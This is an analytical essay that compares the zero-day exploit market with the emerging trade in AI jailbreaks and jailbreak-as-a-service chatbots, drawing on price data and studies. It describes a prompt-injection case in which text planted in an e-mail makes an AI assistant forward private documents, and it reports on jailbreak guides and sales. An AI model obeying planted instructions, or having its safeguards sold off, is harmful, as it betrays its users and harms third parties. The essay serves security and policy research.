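# Would dangerous AI findings be sold or hoarded instead of reported? What the exploit market suggests

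## The exploit trade and the AI findings compared with it

Outsiders report many security flaws to the companies that make the software, but some sell the flaws they find instead. The buyer is usually a firm that resells to governments. The sale is secret, and the software company keeps shipping software that contains the flaw. The trade has price lists, and buyers offer several million dollars for the most sought-after exploits.

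People who study AI systems may discover how to get past a chatbot's safeguards, or that a model can help build a weapon. Like people who discover exploits, they can report such a finding to the model's developer, sell it, or keep it secret. Someone who knows the exploit trade might predict that some dangerous findings will never reach the developer. The argument for this prediction has four premises and needs some background first.

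### One iPhone flaw, two routes

Suppose a researcher discovers that the iPhone mishandles a certain kind of image file. The flaw is a zero-day because Apple does not know about it and no fix exists. ForkLog's *The zero-day market* explains that the name refers to the zero days the developer has to remove the threat.

The flaw is a mistake in code, and to use it the researcher has to write an exploit, which is working code that turns the flaw into access or control. One exploit seldom gets an attacker far on a current phone, because the phone has layers of defences. Buyers therefore want a chain of exploits. One gets the attacker's code running, another breaks out of the compartment that confines it, and a last one reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system. The most valuable chains are "zero-click", meaning that an attacker who starts with a phone number or an e-mail address can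 take control of the device without the owner tapping or opening anything.

Such flaws are found fairly regularly. In September 2026 Apple patched one in CoreGraphics, a graphics component of iOS and macOS, after Meta's product security team reported it. According to *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* (Kovacs, 2026), Apple warned that the flaw had already been used in highly sophisticated attacks. So at least one party knew of the flaw and used it without telling Apple.

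Our researcher can report her flaw to Apple in the hope of a bug bounty, a reward that a vendor pays for a private report of a flaw. Apple asks for a clear explanation, steps that reproduce the problem and, for the full reward, a working exploit. For a zero-click attack, she must hand over the entire exploit chain. Apple rewards only the first complete report, so if she waits, she may lose the whole reward to someone else. She must also say nothing in public until the fix is out, which in most cases takes less than 90 days. Apple normally decides on the reward after it has resolved the problem, but it pays sooner if she has captured a "Target Flag", a marker built into Apple's systems that lets a finder prove how deep an exploit went. Apple will also name her in the security advisory if she likes.

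Or she can sell it to a broker, a firm that buys exploits, often develops them into finished products, and resells them, usually to government intelligence and military agencies. Brokers do not tell the vendor about the flaw. Fortune (2016), covering the broker Exodus Intelligence, explained that a company can patch a flaw once it hears of it, which makes the exploit useless. Exodus generally paid more than Apple's bounty programme did at the time, and finders who kept quiet could receive a quarterly bonus. Some brokers use contracts to keep finders quiet. According to ForkLog, Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, has the finder sign a non-disclosure agreement. The researcher gets paid, but every iPhone stays vulnerable to the broker's customers and to anyone else who finds the same flaw.

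### What brokers and Apple offer

Crowdfense publishes the prices it will pay. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which draws on public price lists as of early 2026, reports that Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain and $5 million for the Android equivalent. The offer for a chain that begins when the owner opens a page in Safari, Apple's browser, is $2.5 million to $3.5 million.

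Apple lists a maximum of $2 million for a zero-click network attack that reaches the kernel, and $1 million for a browser attack that does the same. In both cases, the broker offers two and a half to three and a half times as much as the vendor. The gap is real, but smaller than one would expect from the trade's reputation.

The gap was wider until recently. Apple doubled its top award from $1 million to $2 million in November 2025, and it pays bonuses for some attacks, such as those that get past Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with stricter protections. With every bonus, the award comes to about $5 million, the bottom of Crowdfense's range. According to SecurityWeek, Apple told reporters that a reward of that size was neither easy nor likely. Few finders come near these sums. When Apple announced the increase, it had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average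 of roughly $44,000, though several single reports had earned $500,000.

For other targets the gap is harder to measure. Google's record bounty as of 2022 was $605,000, for a chain of five Android flaws. Crowdfense's Android offer is about eight times that, but this compares an actual payment with an advertised one. TrendAI calculates a ratio of 20 to 40 for phones by comparing Crowdfense's list with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that TrendAI's own Zero Day Initiative runs, so the ratio does not measure what a finder gives up by going to Apple. For home routers and similar devices the same comparison gives a ratio of only 2 to 5, so how much secrecy adds to the price evidently depends a good deal on the target.

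The largest advertised price dates from 2023, when Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its offer for full iPhone or Android chains from $200,000 to as much as $20 million and said the end user was a country outside NATO, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. One commentator in CPO Magazine called the sum irrationally high. The United States sanctioned the firm and its founder, Sergey Zelenyuk, in February 2026. Crowdfense's top offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to as much as $9 million in 2024, the latter for zero-click chains that arrive by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

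All of these are offers, and an offer is no record of a sale. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of court records, leaks and press reports, keeps the two apart and puts what brokers have historically paid at 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised ceilings. That range deserves some caution, but the sales in the compilation do look modest beside the lists. The FBI paid $900,000 for the exploit that opened an iPhone 5C in 2016. An insider at an American defence contractor got $1.3 million from Operation Zero for eight stolen exploits, or about $160,000 apiece. (The second case is weaker evidence of a discount than it looks, since the $20 million was for a complete phone chain and the eight exploits need not have been anything of the kind.)

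A company may also advertise prices it cannot pay. Krebs on Security (2026) investigated IRIS C2, a Virginia company that advertised payouts of $10,000 to $7 million, the same maximum as Crowdfense's for an iPhone. It found that the operators were two convicted felons who had previously set up fake intelligence companies, and that the business behind IRIS C2 appeared to hold no direct government contracts. However, Zelenyuk told TechCrunch in 2023 that his competitors were probably paying more than their public lists, which they had not updated. He had an interest in making his own offer look normal. Public lists can overstate or understate what brokers pay, and they are better evidence that brokers want exploits than of what a finder would receive.

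### Four kinds of AI finding

The term "AI vulnerability" covers discoveries with little in common. Four kinds matter here, and they differ in who could fix the problem and who gets hurt if nobody does.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak might be a wording that gets one chatbot to answer one question about picking a particular lock, but works for nothing else. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, such as every question about making explosives. The developer can respond by retraining the model or adding filters around it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter its parameters, so the developer can improve the next version but cannot recall the copies already out. Because the user wanted the answer, the people at risk are mostly third parties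 whom the user goes on to harm.

An agent exploit is an attack that makes someone else's AI agent act against its user. For example, an attacker might plant text in an e-mail to someone whose AI assistant can read and send messages. The assistant treats the text as an instruction and forwards private documents to a stranger. The victim is the user, just as the victim of an iPhone exploit is the phone's owner. But responsibility for the fix is shared more widely, because the model's developer can make the model more resistant to planted text, and the company that built the assistant can restrict what it may do without asking.

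Another kind of finding is an ordinary software flaw in the website, servers or programming tools around a model. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had such a flaw. Its servers failed to check the name of a code branch properly, so an attacker could insert commands, steal access tokens and read or change a victim's entire codebase. OpenAI received the report in December 2025 and had patched the flaw by early February 2026. For flaws like this, the vendor can issue a fix, the customers bear the harm, and the established bounty system applies almost unchanged. Apple's bounty list already covers the servers that process requests to its AI features, with up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's own code on them.

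A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can do something seriously harmful, whether or not safeguards block it. Suppose a tester establishes that a model can guide a beginner through a step in growing a dangerous pathogen that used to require years of laboratory experience. There is no faulty code to patch, but the developer can limit who uses the model, strengthen the safeguards, postpone a release or try to train the ability away. Governments and public health agencies can prepare if somebody tells them. The harm would fall on the public, most of whom have never used the model. The tester may well work for the developer, in which case the people left uninformed are outside the company.

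### What a finder can do

Whatever the finding, the finder has four options. She can report it privately to whoever can fix the problem. She can publish it, so that the developer and potential attackers learn of it at the same time. She can sell it to someone other than the developer. Or she can keep it, whether or not she uses it herself. Selling and keeping both count as withholding, because neither informs whoever can fix the problem.

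Real cases don't always fit these categories. A holder can rent out a flaw rather than sell it. *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (Antipov, 2026) describes an iPhone flaw that nobody had told Apple about. Going by the Russian headline, its finders meant to lease it at a good price rather than get it closed. Someone who publishes a flaw can also face another party's claim to the secret. According to *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026), a judge ordered an iPhone exploit called usbliter8 offline in July 2026 after a lawsuit had accused a researcher of stealing valuable trade secrets.

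The options also differ in how final they are. A finder who publishes gives up the bounty under Apple's rules and has nothing exclusive left to sell. Once a finder reports a flaw, the vendor can start fixing it. Only keeping the finding secret leaves the other three options open, at least until somebody else finds the same thing.

### The argument

In its general form the argument runs as follows.

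- Premise 1: Finders respond to what they gain.
- Premise 2: For some dangerous findings, some outsider values the finding above what the developer pays for a report.
- Premise 3: Finder and buyer can complete a trade even though neither has much reason to trust the other.
- Premise 4: The secret lasts long enough to be worth buying.
- Conclusion: Some dangerous findings will be withheld from the people able to fix them.

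"Gain" in Premise 1 has to mean more than cash. Apple offers finders public credit and doubles a reward they donate to certain charities. TrendAI points out that people who sell to its Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws on to the vendor, accept a lower price and get an assurance about how the information will be used. A finder who turns down a broker's higher bid may therefore still be acting for gain, if gain includes a clear conscience and a good reputation.

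Premise 2 compares two largely unrelated valuations. Apple pays to protect its customers, while a spy agency pays to use the exploit and to avoid the work of developing it. Apple estimates that the most advanced spyware chains cost millions of dollars to develop. A similar gap in valuations is not guaranteed for a jailbreak or a dangerous-capability finding, because it requires a buyer who values the finding more than the AI developer does.

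The distrust in Premise 3 is mutual. If the finder shows the buyer enough to prove that the exploit works, the buyer may no longer need to pay for it. If the buyer pays first, the finder can still sell the exploit again or report it to Apple. Exodus partly addresses this second risk by paying a bonus every quarter for as long as the finder stays silent.

As for Premise 4, eWeek's *Demand for Zero-Day Flaws Drives Bug Bounties to Exceed $1 Million* pointed out in 2015 that the buyer of an exploit always risks getting little for his money, because the software vendor may find and fix the flaw independently. According to ForkLog, this risk has since grown because faster updates from Apple and Google have shortened the shelf life of exploits, which is how long a secret flaw keeps working. The amount a buyer will pay depends on both the exploit's shelf life and what it can do.

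The argument works only if all four premises hold for the same finding. It is not enough for one jailbreak to have eager buyers and another to keep working for a long time, or for findings that are not dangerous to sell well. But the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises are false, because it concerns withholding, and a finder can keep a discovery to herself without a buyer, a price or a way of trading with strangers. Even if no sizeable market in AI findings ever develops, dangerous findings might still go unreported because their finders have some other reason to stay silent.

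## What makes a secret flaw worth keeping or selling

Programs contain a great many flaws, and only a few of them are worth hiding. For secrecy to pay, five conditions have to hold.

- The flaw opens something valuable.
- The buyer has no cheaper way in.
- Few other people know about it.
- It lasts.
- The buyer can check it before paying.

A finder who wants to sell a flaw needs all five conditions, but an intelligence agency that finds one and plans to use it can ignore the last, since it has nobody to convince.

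### Valuable access and cheaper substitutes

Buyers pay for the access a flaw gives them. Charlie Miller, a security researcher who spent five years at the National Security Agency (NSA), later tried to sell exploits himself. His paper *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) lists the factors that seem to set the price, some of which he got from buyers: how many people use the program, whether it runs by default, whether the attacker needs a password or needs the victim to click on something, and whether the exploit works every time.

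Exploit developers often have to guess what their customers want, and a finished exploit may not sell. Ablon and Bogart (2017) interviewed developers for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. One group estimated that half its exploits went unsold, while another said that 99 per cent went to customers.

The price also has a ceiling, which is the cost of getting the same access some other way. The buyer might build an exploit in-house. Ablon and Bogart put the labour cost at roughly $30,000, assuming a salary of $150,000, a month to find a flaw and 22 days to write the exploit. Most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000 at the time, so buyers were paying well above the cost of labour. (The estimate leaves out equipment and every search that finds nothing, so the true saving from building in-house is smaller than it looks.)

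The buyer also might not need a secret flaw. Many users never install the fixes for known flaws, and others will give away their passwords in reply to a convincing e-mail. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) cites Verizon's finding that 22 per cent of breaches involved abused credentials, such as passwords. It also notes that the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each e-mail account it broke into. A client who wants to read one inbox, and can do so at that price, has little reason to spend millions on an iPhone exploit chain. The very high prices make sense only for well-defended targets that the buyer cannot reach more cheaply.

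### How many people know

Every additional person who knows about a flaw might report it, resell it, or use it so carelessly that the victim notices. A rival government that knows about it can protect its own computers. Buyers therefore generally demand exclusivity, and seem to pay for it. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* reports that the Italian surveillance company Hacking Team, whose files leaked in 2015, paid $39,000 to $45,000 for each of three non-exclusive Adobe Flash exploits. It paid $80,500 for exclusive rights to an Adobe Reader exploit and $95,000 for exclusive rights to a Windows exploit. These are different products, so the comparison is only suggestive.

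Exclusivity is hard to enforce, since the seller still knows the secret after the sale. Miller quotes Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity bought flaws: "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not." Sellers have the same worry about brokers, and one team told Ablon and Bogart that brokers had resold its exploits to several parties. A hint may also spoil a secret, because experienced developers who hear that a particular piece of code contains a flaw can often find it themselves.

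### How long it lasts, and what that makes it worth

A secret flaw earns something for its holder until somebody closes it. Let v be its yearly value while it works, r the yearly discount rate (how much less the holder values money that comes a year later), and λ the yearly chance that someone fixes or rediscovers it. The flaw is then worth

V = v / (r + λ)

The chance that the flaw still works after t years is e^(−λt), and a dollar that arrives in t years is worth e^(−rt) today. Today's value of the expected income therefore shrinks at the combined rate r + λ, so the risk of losing the flaw acts exactly like extra interest. Adding up v·e^(−(r+λ)t) over all future time gives V = v / (r + λ). V is the most that a buyer with these numbers should pay, and the seller may well get less.

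The best public evidence on λ comes from Ablon and Bogart, who obtained an anonymous research group's records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records included the dates when the group found a flaw, when it finished the exploit and, if an outsider disclosed the flaw, when that happened. The lifetime estimate uses the 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and were either still secret or disclosed by outsiders. Many of these were still secret when the data ended, so averaging only the completed lifetimes would have made exploits look shorter-lived than they were. Ablon and Bogart instead used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

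The exploits had an estimated average life of 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. The median was about five years, and a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. The risk of losing an exploit looked roughly constant over time, at a rate λ of 1/6.9, or 0.145 a year, which corresponds to a 13.5 per cent chance of loss within a year. With v at $1 million and r at 0.1, V is $1 million divided by 0.245, or about $4.1 million. The confidence interval for λ gives a range of $3.5 million to $4.7 million.

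λ should probably be higher, because the average of 6.9 years leaves out flaws that disappeared when the vendor rewrote the code without noticing them. The full set of 207 contained 21 of these, against 75 that outsiders had disclosed, so including them would raise λ by about a quarter. The developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed thought most of their exploits stopped working this way. If they were right, λ is at least twice what the 6.9-year average implies.

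The nine exploits that the group had bought from outsiders did much worse, and none survived. Two disappeared when the vendor rewrote the code, and the other seven lasted 521 days on average. The sample is tiny, but these are the only exploits in the study that we know the group bought, so a buyer ought to care more about them than about the ones the group found itself.

| Assumption about λ | λ | V, if v = $1 million and r = 0.1 |
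|---|---|---|
| Average life of 6.9 years | 0.145 | $4.1 million |
| Adding the 21 flaws lost to rewritten code | 0.186 | $3.5 million |
| Rewritten code ends as many exploits as disclosure does | 0.29 | $2.6 million |
| Average life of 521 days, as for the bought exploits | 0.70 | $1.25 million |

Ellis thinks that the RAND figures almost certainly overstate how long an exploit lasts in 2026. Part of his case is that vendors now use AI to find flaws before attackers can use them. He also notes that the delay before a fix reaches users has barely changed, so it is hard to say how far λ has risen. (A jailbreak can go through the same formula with its own v and λ.)

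The yearly value, v, also has to account for maintenance, because vendors keep changing their software and someone has to keep the exploit working. In Ellis's example, a $7 million chain needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, which takes $2.4 million a year off v. Many buyers don't want a flaw forever. Some sellers lease exploits, typically for about two years, and with RAND's value of λ, a two-year lease of our flaw is worth about $1.6 million. One development team told Ablon and Bogart that it preferred its flaws to stop being usable after 18 months, so that customers would come back for new ones.

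### Two measures of rediscovery

Ablon and Bogart also reported that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a year. Using this figure as λ would wrongly raise V to $6.4 million. It is a median across separate one-year windows, and it is a share of a stockpile that includes flaws of unknown status and flaws that rewritten code had already removed. Among the 127 exploits in the lifetime estimate, 26 died in their first year, or about a fifth. The share discovered also varies greatly with the length of the window, from 0.87 per cent for 90 days to about 40 per cent for the whole 14 years in the same records.

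Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reported higher rediscovery rates in 2017, mainly because they studied flaws that people had reported to the makers of widely used software such as browsers. Many people search that code with similar tools, and two reports of the same flaw end up in the same records. Ablon and Bogart instead compared one expert team's private collection of flaws with those that later became public. Such teams often search by hand and may look in different places from bounty hunters, which would explain the smaller overlap.

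The RAND method also misses any flaw that a second team found and kept quiet, because it counts only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry mostly about rivals who rediscover a flaw in secret. This omission matters less for the value formula than it seems, because a flaw keeps working until somebody reports it or the vendor changes the code. It matters more for the public, who may be exposed to two attackers instead of one. A finder who hopes for a bounty should probably pay more attention to the higher rates, since she is racing the people whose reports Herr and his colleagues counted.

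### Proving a secret without giving it away

A seller has trouble proving that her exploit works because a buyer cannot judge information until he has it, and then he no longer needs to pay for it. This is known as Arrow's information paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. Someone selling a used car doesn't have this problem, because a buyer can test-drive the car and still has to pay to keep it.

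Miller explains how little a seller can safely reveal about a flaw. If she tells a buyer that it is in a certain file-server program, can be exploited without a password, and belongs to a common class of memory error, he has only a small amount of code to search and may find the flaw without her. Telling him which version introduced it can be just as risky, because he can compare that version with the one before.

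In 2005 Miller found a flaw in a common Linux service, and after a long dispute with the NSA over whether it was classified, he was free to sell it in July 2006. A friend's company approached government agencies for a 10 per cent cut. One agency offered $10,000. Another agreed to pay $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and it agreed so quickly that Miller suspected he had asked for too little. He handed the exploit over for testing. Two weeks later the agency was still testing, and he had neither the money nor sole possession of the secret. He settled for $50,000 with no condition about the version, and the cheque came the following week. He presumably gave up some of the other $30,000 to remove that condition, but he was also bargaining with a buyer that already had the exploit.

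Buyers and sellers have several ways of coping, none of them complete.

Miller describes testing an exploit in a supervised demonstration. The buyer installs his own copy of the software on the machine of the seller, who attacks it over a direct cable and then takes the machine home. This is slow and expensive, and a dishonest seller could still tamper with the hardware. In practice, the established buying programmes named a price only after the finder had submitted everything.

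An escrow service that both sides trust could hold the exploit and the money, check the exploit, and release both together. Miller thought the market badly needed such a service and said that none existed in general form in 2007. Anyone who ran one would also face legal risk if a customer later committed a crime. A broker can do part of the job, but then the seller has to trust the broker.

**Staged payment.** Ellis reports that Maor Shwartz, who founded the brokerage Q-recon, paid no advance. He paid the seller part of the price once the exploit had passed its tests, which took about 14 days, and the rest over three to six months. Hacking Team paid for one Flash exploit in monthly instalments of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and for another in instalments of 60, 20 and 20. Instalments let the buyer withhold money if the seller talks or the flaw dies early. The cost to an honest seller depends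 on the flaw's shelf life. The chance that a flaw dies within six months is about 7 per cent with λ at 0.145, and about 30 per cent at the rate for the nine bought exploits.

**Reputation.** Miller believed his former job made the agency more willing to trust him. In a later sale, the prospective buyer asked to speak to people they both knew. Public ratings like eBay's would help less, because nobody sells enough exploits to build a long record. Ellis paraphrases the exploit developer Mark Dowd as saying that his former company accepted new customers only if existing customers it trusted vouched for them.

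A seller can also post a cryptographic hash of her exploit, a short string that later proves she had the file without revealing its contents. Miller did this while he waited, hiding the hash in a bogus message to a public mailing list. The hash protects her claim to the discovery but doesn't help her get paid. If a buyer cheats her, she can publish the flaw and destroy its value for both of them, a threat that may keep some buyers honest.

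Selling a flaw takes time, and the vendor may fix it first. In January 2007 an acquaintance asked Miller to help sell a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint. Miller guessed that it might be worth $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company. Offers came in as low as $5,000, and he talked one company up from $8,000 to $12,000. Then he learned that Microsoft had fixed the flaw, 24 days after its discovery.

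### When reporting beats selling

These risks come out of the price a finder can expect, so she shouldn't compare a bounty directly with a broker's offer. She does better to report when

pB + R − C > qS − L − M

Here B is the bounty, p is the chance of getting it, R is the value of the credit to her reputation, and C is the cost of reporting, including her time dealing with the vendor. If she sells, S is the sale price and q is the chance that she finds a buyer and gets paid. L is the legal risk and M is the moral cost, both in dollars. M is the amount she would give up to avoid having sold a flaw that someone may use against, for example, a journalist.

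Suppose the vendor offers $200,000 and a broker offers $500,000. The finder has an 80 per cent chance of getting the bounty, values the credit at $40,000 and expects $10,000 worth of trouble from reporting. Reporting is therefore worth $160,000 + $40,000 − $10,000, or $190,000. She has no contacts in the trade and gives herself a 50 per cent chance of completing a sale. If she puts the legal risk at $30,000 and the moral cost at $50,000, selling is worth $250,000 − $30,000 − $50,000, or $170,000. She reports the flaw even though the broker offers two and a half times as much, and she would do so for any bounty above $175,000.

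Suppose a second finder is the same except that he has sold before, has a 90 per cent chance of completing the sale, and has no moral qualms. Selling is worth $420,000 to him. The vendor would have to offer almost $490,000 to change his mind, so the bounty that persuades the first finder has no effect on him.

Schneier argued in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* that the economics of finding flaws favoured disclosure while notoriety was the main reward, and that the new market changed this for the worse. In terms of the rule, R used to be large compared with S, and then S grew. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian went further in a 2012 keynote, saying that vendors would never win a bidding war with the NSA (Cluley, 2012, *Google and Microsoft can’t outbid the US govt*). He was probably right, but a vendor can lose the bidding war and still receive most of the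 reports, provided that most finders resemble the first one.

Some evidence suggests that many researchers choose buyers who report flaws to vendors, even when others might pay more. The established programmes of 2007 bought flaws for about $2,000 to $10,000 and generally passed them on to the vendors. Miller thought other routes might pay orders of magnitude more, but he was not surprised that so many researchers chose the programmes, because they were fairly safe and quick. Selling through a broker to a higher-paying buyer typically took one to two months, and sometimes more than four. Ablon and Bogart found that, with a few exceptions, the vendor and government markets do not overlap, mostly because they offer different incentives. The exceptions still matter, because one experienced seller with a good iPhone exploit chain can do more damage than a hundred people with minor flaws.

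The rule also assumes that the finder would benefit from either reporting the flaw or selling it. If the vendor pays nothing and is tiresome to deal with, and no buyer wants the flaw, the finder loses by reporting and gains nothing by selling. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart about an under-appreciated set of such flaws, which are useless for operations and a nuisance to disclose, so they are neither used nor reported.

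## Who has sold jailbreaks, and for how much

Premise 3, that finder and buyer can complete a trade, is partly documented for jailbreaks, which people have offered for sale since at least 2023. But someone who pays a jailbreak seller usually gets a month's use of a chatbot, while a broker who buys an iPhone exploit chain gets a secret that few other people know.

### Free prompts on Reddit and Discord

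In the first year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many people gave jailbreaks away. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The 14 sources included three sections of Reddit, six servers on the chat platform Discord, and three websites for swapping prompts. They counted 1,405 jailbreaks, relying mostly on the labels users had put on their own posts. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts by hand and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

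The jailbreaks were posted by 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The study also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", but these appear to be clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. One website let visitors vote on which prompts worked best. From September 2023, more than three quarters of new jailbreaks appeared on websites such as FlowGPT, where anyone could copy them.

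Posting a jailbreak on Reddit publishes it rather than withholding it, since OpenAI's staff can read Reddit as easily as anyone else. But Shen and colleagues looked only at places where people share prompts, so they could not measure how many jailbreaks people kept back to sell.

Some people have tried to sell jailbreaks. *Shadowy innovation*, from the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports 249 offers in 2023 to "distribute and sell" sets of jailbreak prompts. The figure doesn't separate giveaways from sales, and it comes with no prices or count of how many offers found a buyer. Some of the collections in circulation also contained prompts for legitimate tasks.

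### Fourteen chatbots for criminals

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to buy malicious chatbot services. They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. After filtering these with GPT-4 and checking the results by hand, they had 25 listings, from five of the sites, for chatbots that promised to write malicious code, phishing e-mails or scam websites. One vendor had posted 11 of the 25 listings. In total, the listings advertised 14 services.

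Some of these services passed the customer's questions to an OpenAI model along with a jailbreak. Others used a model that had no safeguards. Eight charged by the month, from $64.98 for EscapeGPT to $199 for BlackhatGPT. Evil-GPT cost $10 outright and WolfGPT $150. DarkGPT charged 78 cents for 50 messages. CodeGPT and MakerGPT, which relied on jailbreak prompts, each charged ten "bytes", a token that members of the site Hack Forums use among themselves.

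Lin and colleagues got working copies of nine services, two for free and seven by purchase. They also paid the sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT, who sent nothing. The seller of DarkBERT turned them away after they asked what the product could do, apparently because he suspected they were researchers. Ten purchases is a small sample, but it suggests that strangers can complete this trade more often than not, and that buyers are cheated fairly regularly.

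Two of the purchased chatbots, DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, often wrote malicious code that compiled and that the virus scanners on VirusTotal failed to flag. By March 2024, only four of the nine chatbots still worked, although 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up. Three had stopped working because OpenAI retired the older models they depended on, and two because their websites had shut down.

Lin and colleagues also found one of the few records of actual payments. WormGPT's seller took payments at one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address, and transactions in both currencies are public. Between July 20 and September 12, 2023, the two addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325, or nearly $16,000 a month.

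WormGPT may have been partly a fraud. Lin and colleagues paid for it and got nothing, and several people on the forums complained of the same thing. The ledger shows that people wanted an unrestricted chatbot enough to pay for one, but not how many of them received it. The 27 payments in Bitcoin averaged almost $1,000 and the 57 in Ethereum about $27, which is odd because Lin and colleagues say that the amounts matched WormGPT's prices. Together, the payments come to less than the $39,000 to $45,000 that Hacking Team paid for each of its non-exclusive Flash exploits.

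### What changed by 2026

Demand for chatbots made for criminals seems to have faded. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) gathered 97,895 threads that mentioned AI from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums. The threads had started between November 2022 and December 2025. The researchers used software to sort them by topic and analysed about 3,200 closely.

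Forum members were curious about "Dark AI", their name for chatbots without safeguards, but mostly wanted it for free. Many complained that it produced no usable code without expert help, and Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had built working tools with it. Despite its press coverage, WormGPT always came up in fewer than 25 threads a month. By 2025 members had largely turned to jailbreaking ordinary chatbots, but were growing frustrated with that too, partly because a method usually worked for a week at most.

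Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots, along with services for people whose accounts had been banned. Many customers had simply reached their usage limits and wanted a cheap premium account. Kaspersky had seen the start of this trade in 2023, when sellers offered hacked ChatGPT subscriptions and bundles of automatically registered accounts. Someone who bought a bundle could switch to another account whenever OpenAI closed one.

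Someone can sell a stolen AI account without having discovered anything about the model, and the buyer may have to supply his own jailbreak. Other sellers provide both the account and the jailbreak. Microsoft has brought a case against a group it calls Storm-2139, which it accuses of reselling stolen access to AI services with the safeguards disabled. ReliaQuest, a security company, describes a broad underground market that includes jailbreak prompts, discounted accounts and subscriptions to "dark" models.

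The trade has also spread across several platforms. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, the monitoring firm Open Measures found that people discover jailbreaks on the anonymous message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord, and sell them on the messaging app Telegram. People use X for promotion, although the researcher, Ryan Aliapoulios, called part of his account of X a subjective interpretation.

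Prices for jailbreak prompts on Telegram are hard to find. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, from June 2026, mentions "low-cost" jailbreak prompts, but only as one forum user's claim. ZeroFox's researchers themselves saw jailbreaks for two Claude models offered on Telegram, and a seller there who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model. These offers did not include prices.

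Anthropic released Fable 5, then its newest public model, on June 9, 2026. According to the same report, a Russian-speaking forum member called d4rm3an claimed the next day to have got around some of its restrictions. He posted the complete file on the forum with a demonstration and an explanation. If his claim was true, the jailbreak was about as fresh and rare as one gets, and by the logic of the exploit market he should have looked for an exclusive buyer instead.

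### From a free lesson to a product

Another forum member, "Trim", had a clearer reason for giving his methods away. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, follows his posts. On March 13, 2026, Trim introduced himself on a Russian-language crime forum with a detailed guide to jailbreaking Claude, saying he was new and wanted to earn the other members' trust. The guide also told them where to buy a black-market key to Claude from someone else for $4, the only price it mentioned.

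On June 21 Trim, who had earlier given a free lesson, introduced AI Pentest Checker, a service that scans websites for weaknesses, partly using Claude. He gave the first 50 testers free access and asked for partners who could help him make money from it. Maor calls it a commercially deployed platform but reports no price or paying customers.

His case does show how a finder can gain from a jailbreak without selling it. He gave up his exclusive knowledge by publishing the guide, but he earned a reputation among the people he hoped would use his scanner. In the rule for reporting and selling, reputation (R) was a benefit of reporting to the vendor, but Trim got something like it from criminals by publishing.

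### Subscriptions

Most of the prices from 2025 and 2026 are for services. In February 2025 a BreachForums member called Keanu posted a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with hidden instructions added. The headline of Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* (2025), which reports research by Cato Networks, puts the price of such systems at 60 euros a month.

Kriminal, one of the newest of these services, works in much the same way and has a public website that Google indexes. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that Kriminal is a jailbreak of another company's model, though its advertising denies this. The site's code lists xAI as the main supplier of its answers, and when ThreatDown asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered Grok. Customers can use a limited free version, pay 10 cents a message, or subscribe for $12.99 to $99 a month. Subscriptions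 include roughly 200 to 1,800 messages, at about 5 to 6.5 cents each.

Kriminal's homepage boasts of more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. These are the operators' own figures and may be invented, but they aren't impressive even if we believe them. They come to eight messages per user. At 10 cents each, all 18,400 messages would have brought in $1,840, before Kriminal paid xAI for the answers. (Subscribers who never used their allowance would add to that, and Kriminal also sells extras such as background reports on people for 55 to 90 cents.)

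Luciferus is an uncensored AI model that buyers can use instead of jailbreaking another one. The security company Sophos found it advertised on a hacking forum on August 24, 2026, according to *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026). The seller claimed it was his own model, with 120 billion parameters, but Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was built on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A subscription is advertised at $35, $55 or $75 a month on the forum, but at $22, $34.75 or $47.14 on the seller's own website. The forum prices are more than 50% higher for what looks like the same product, and Sophos could not explain the difference.

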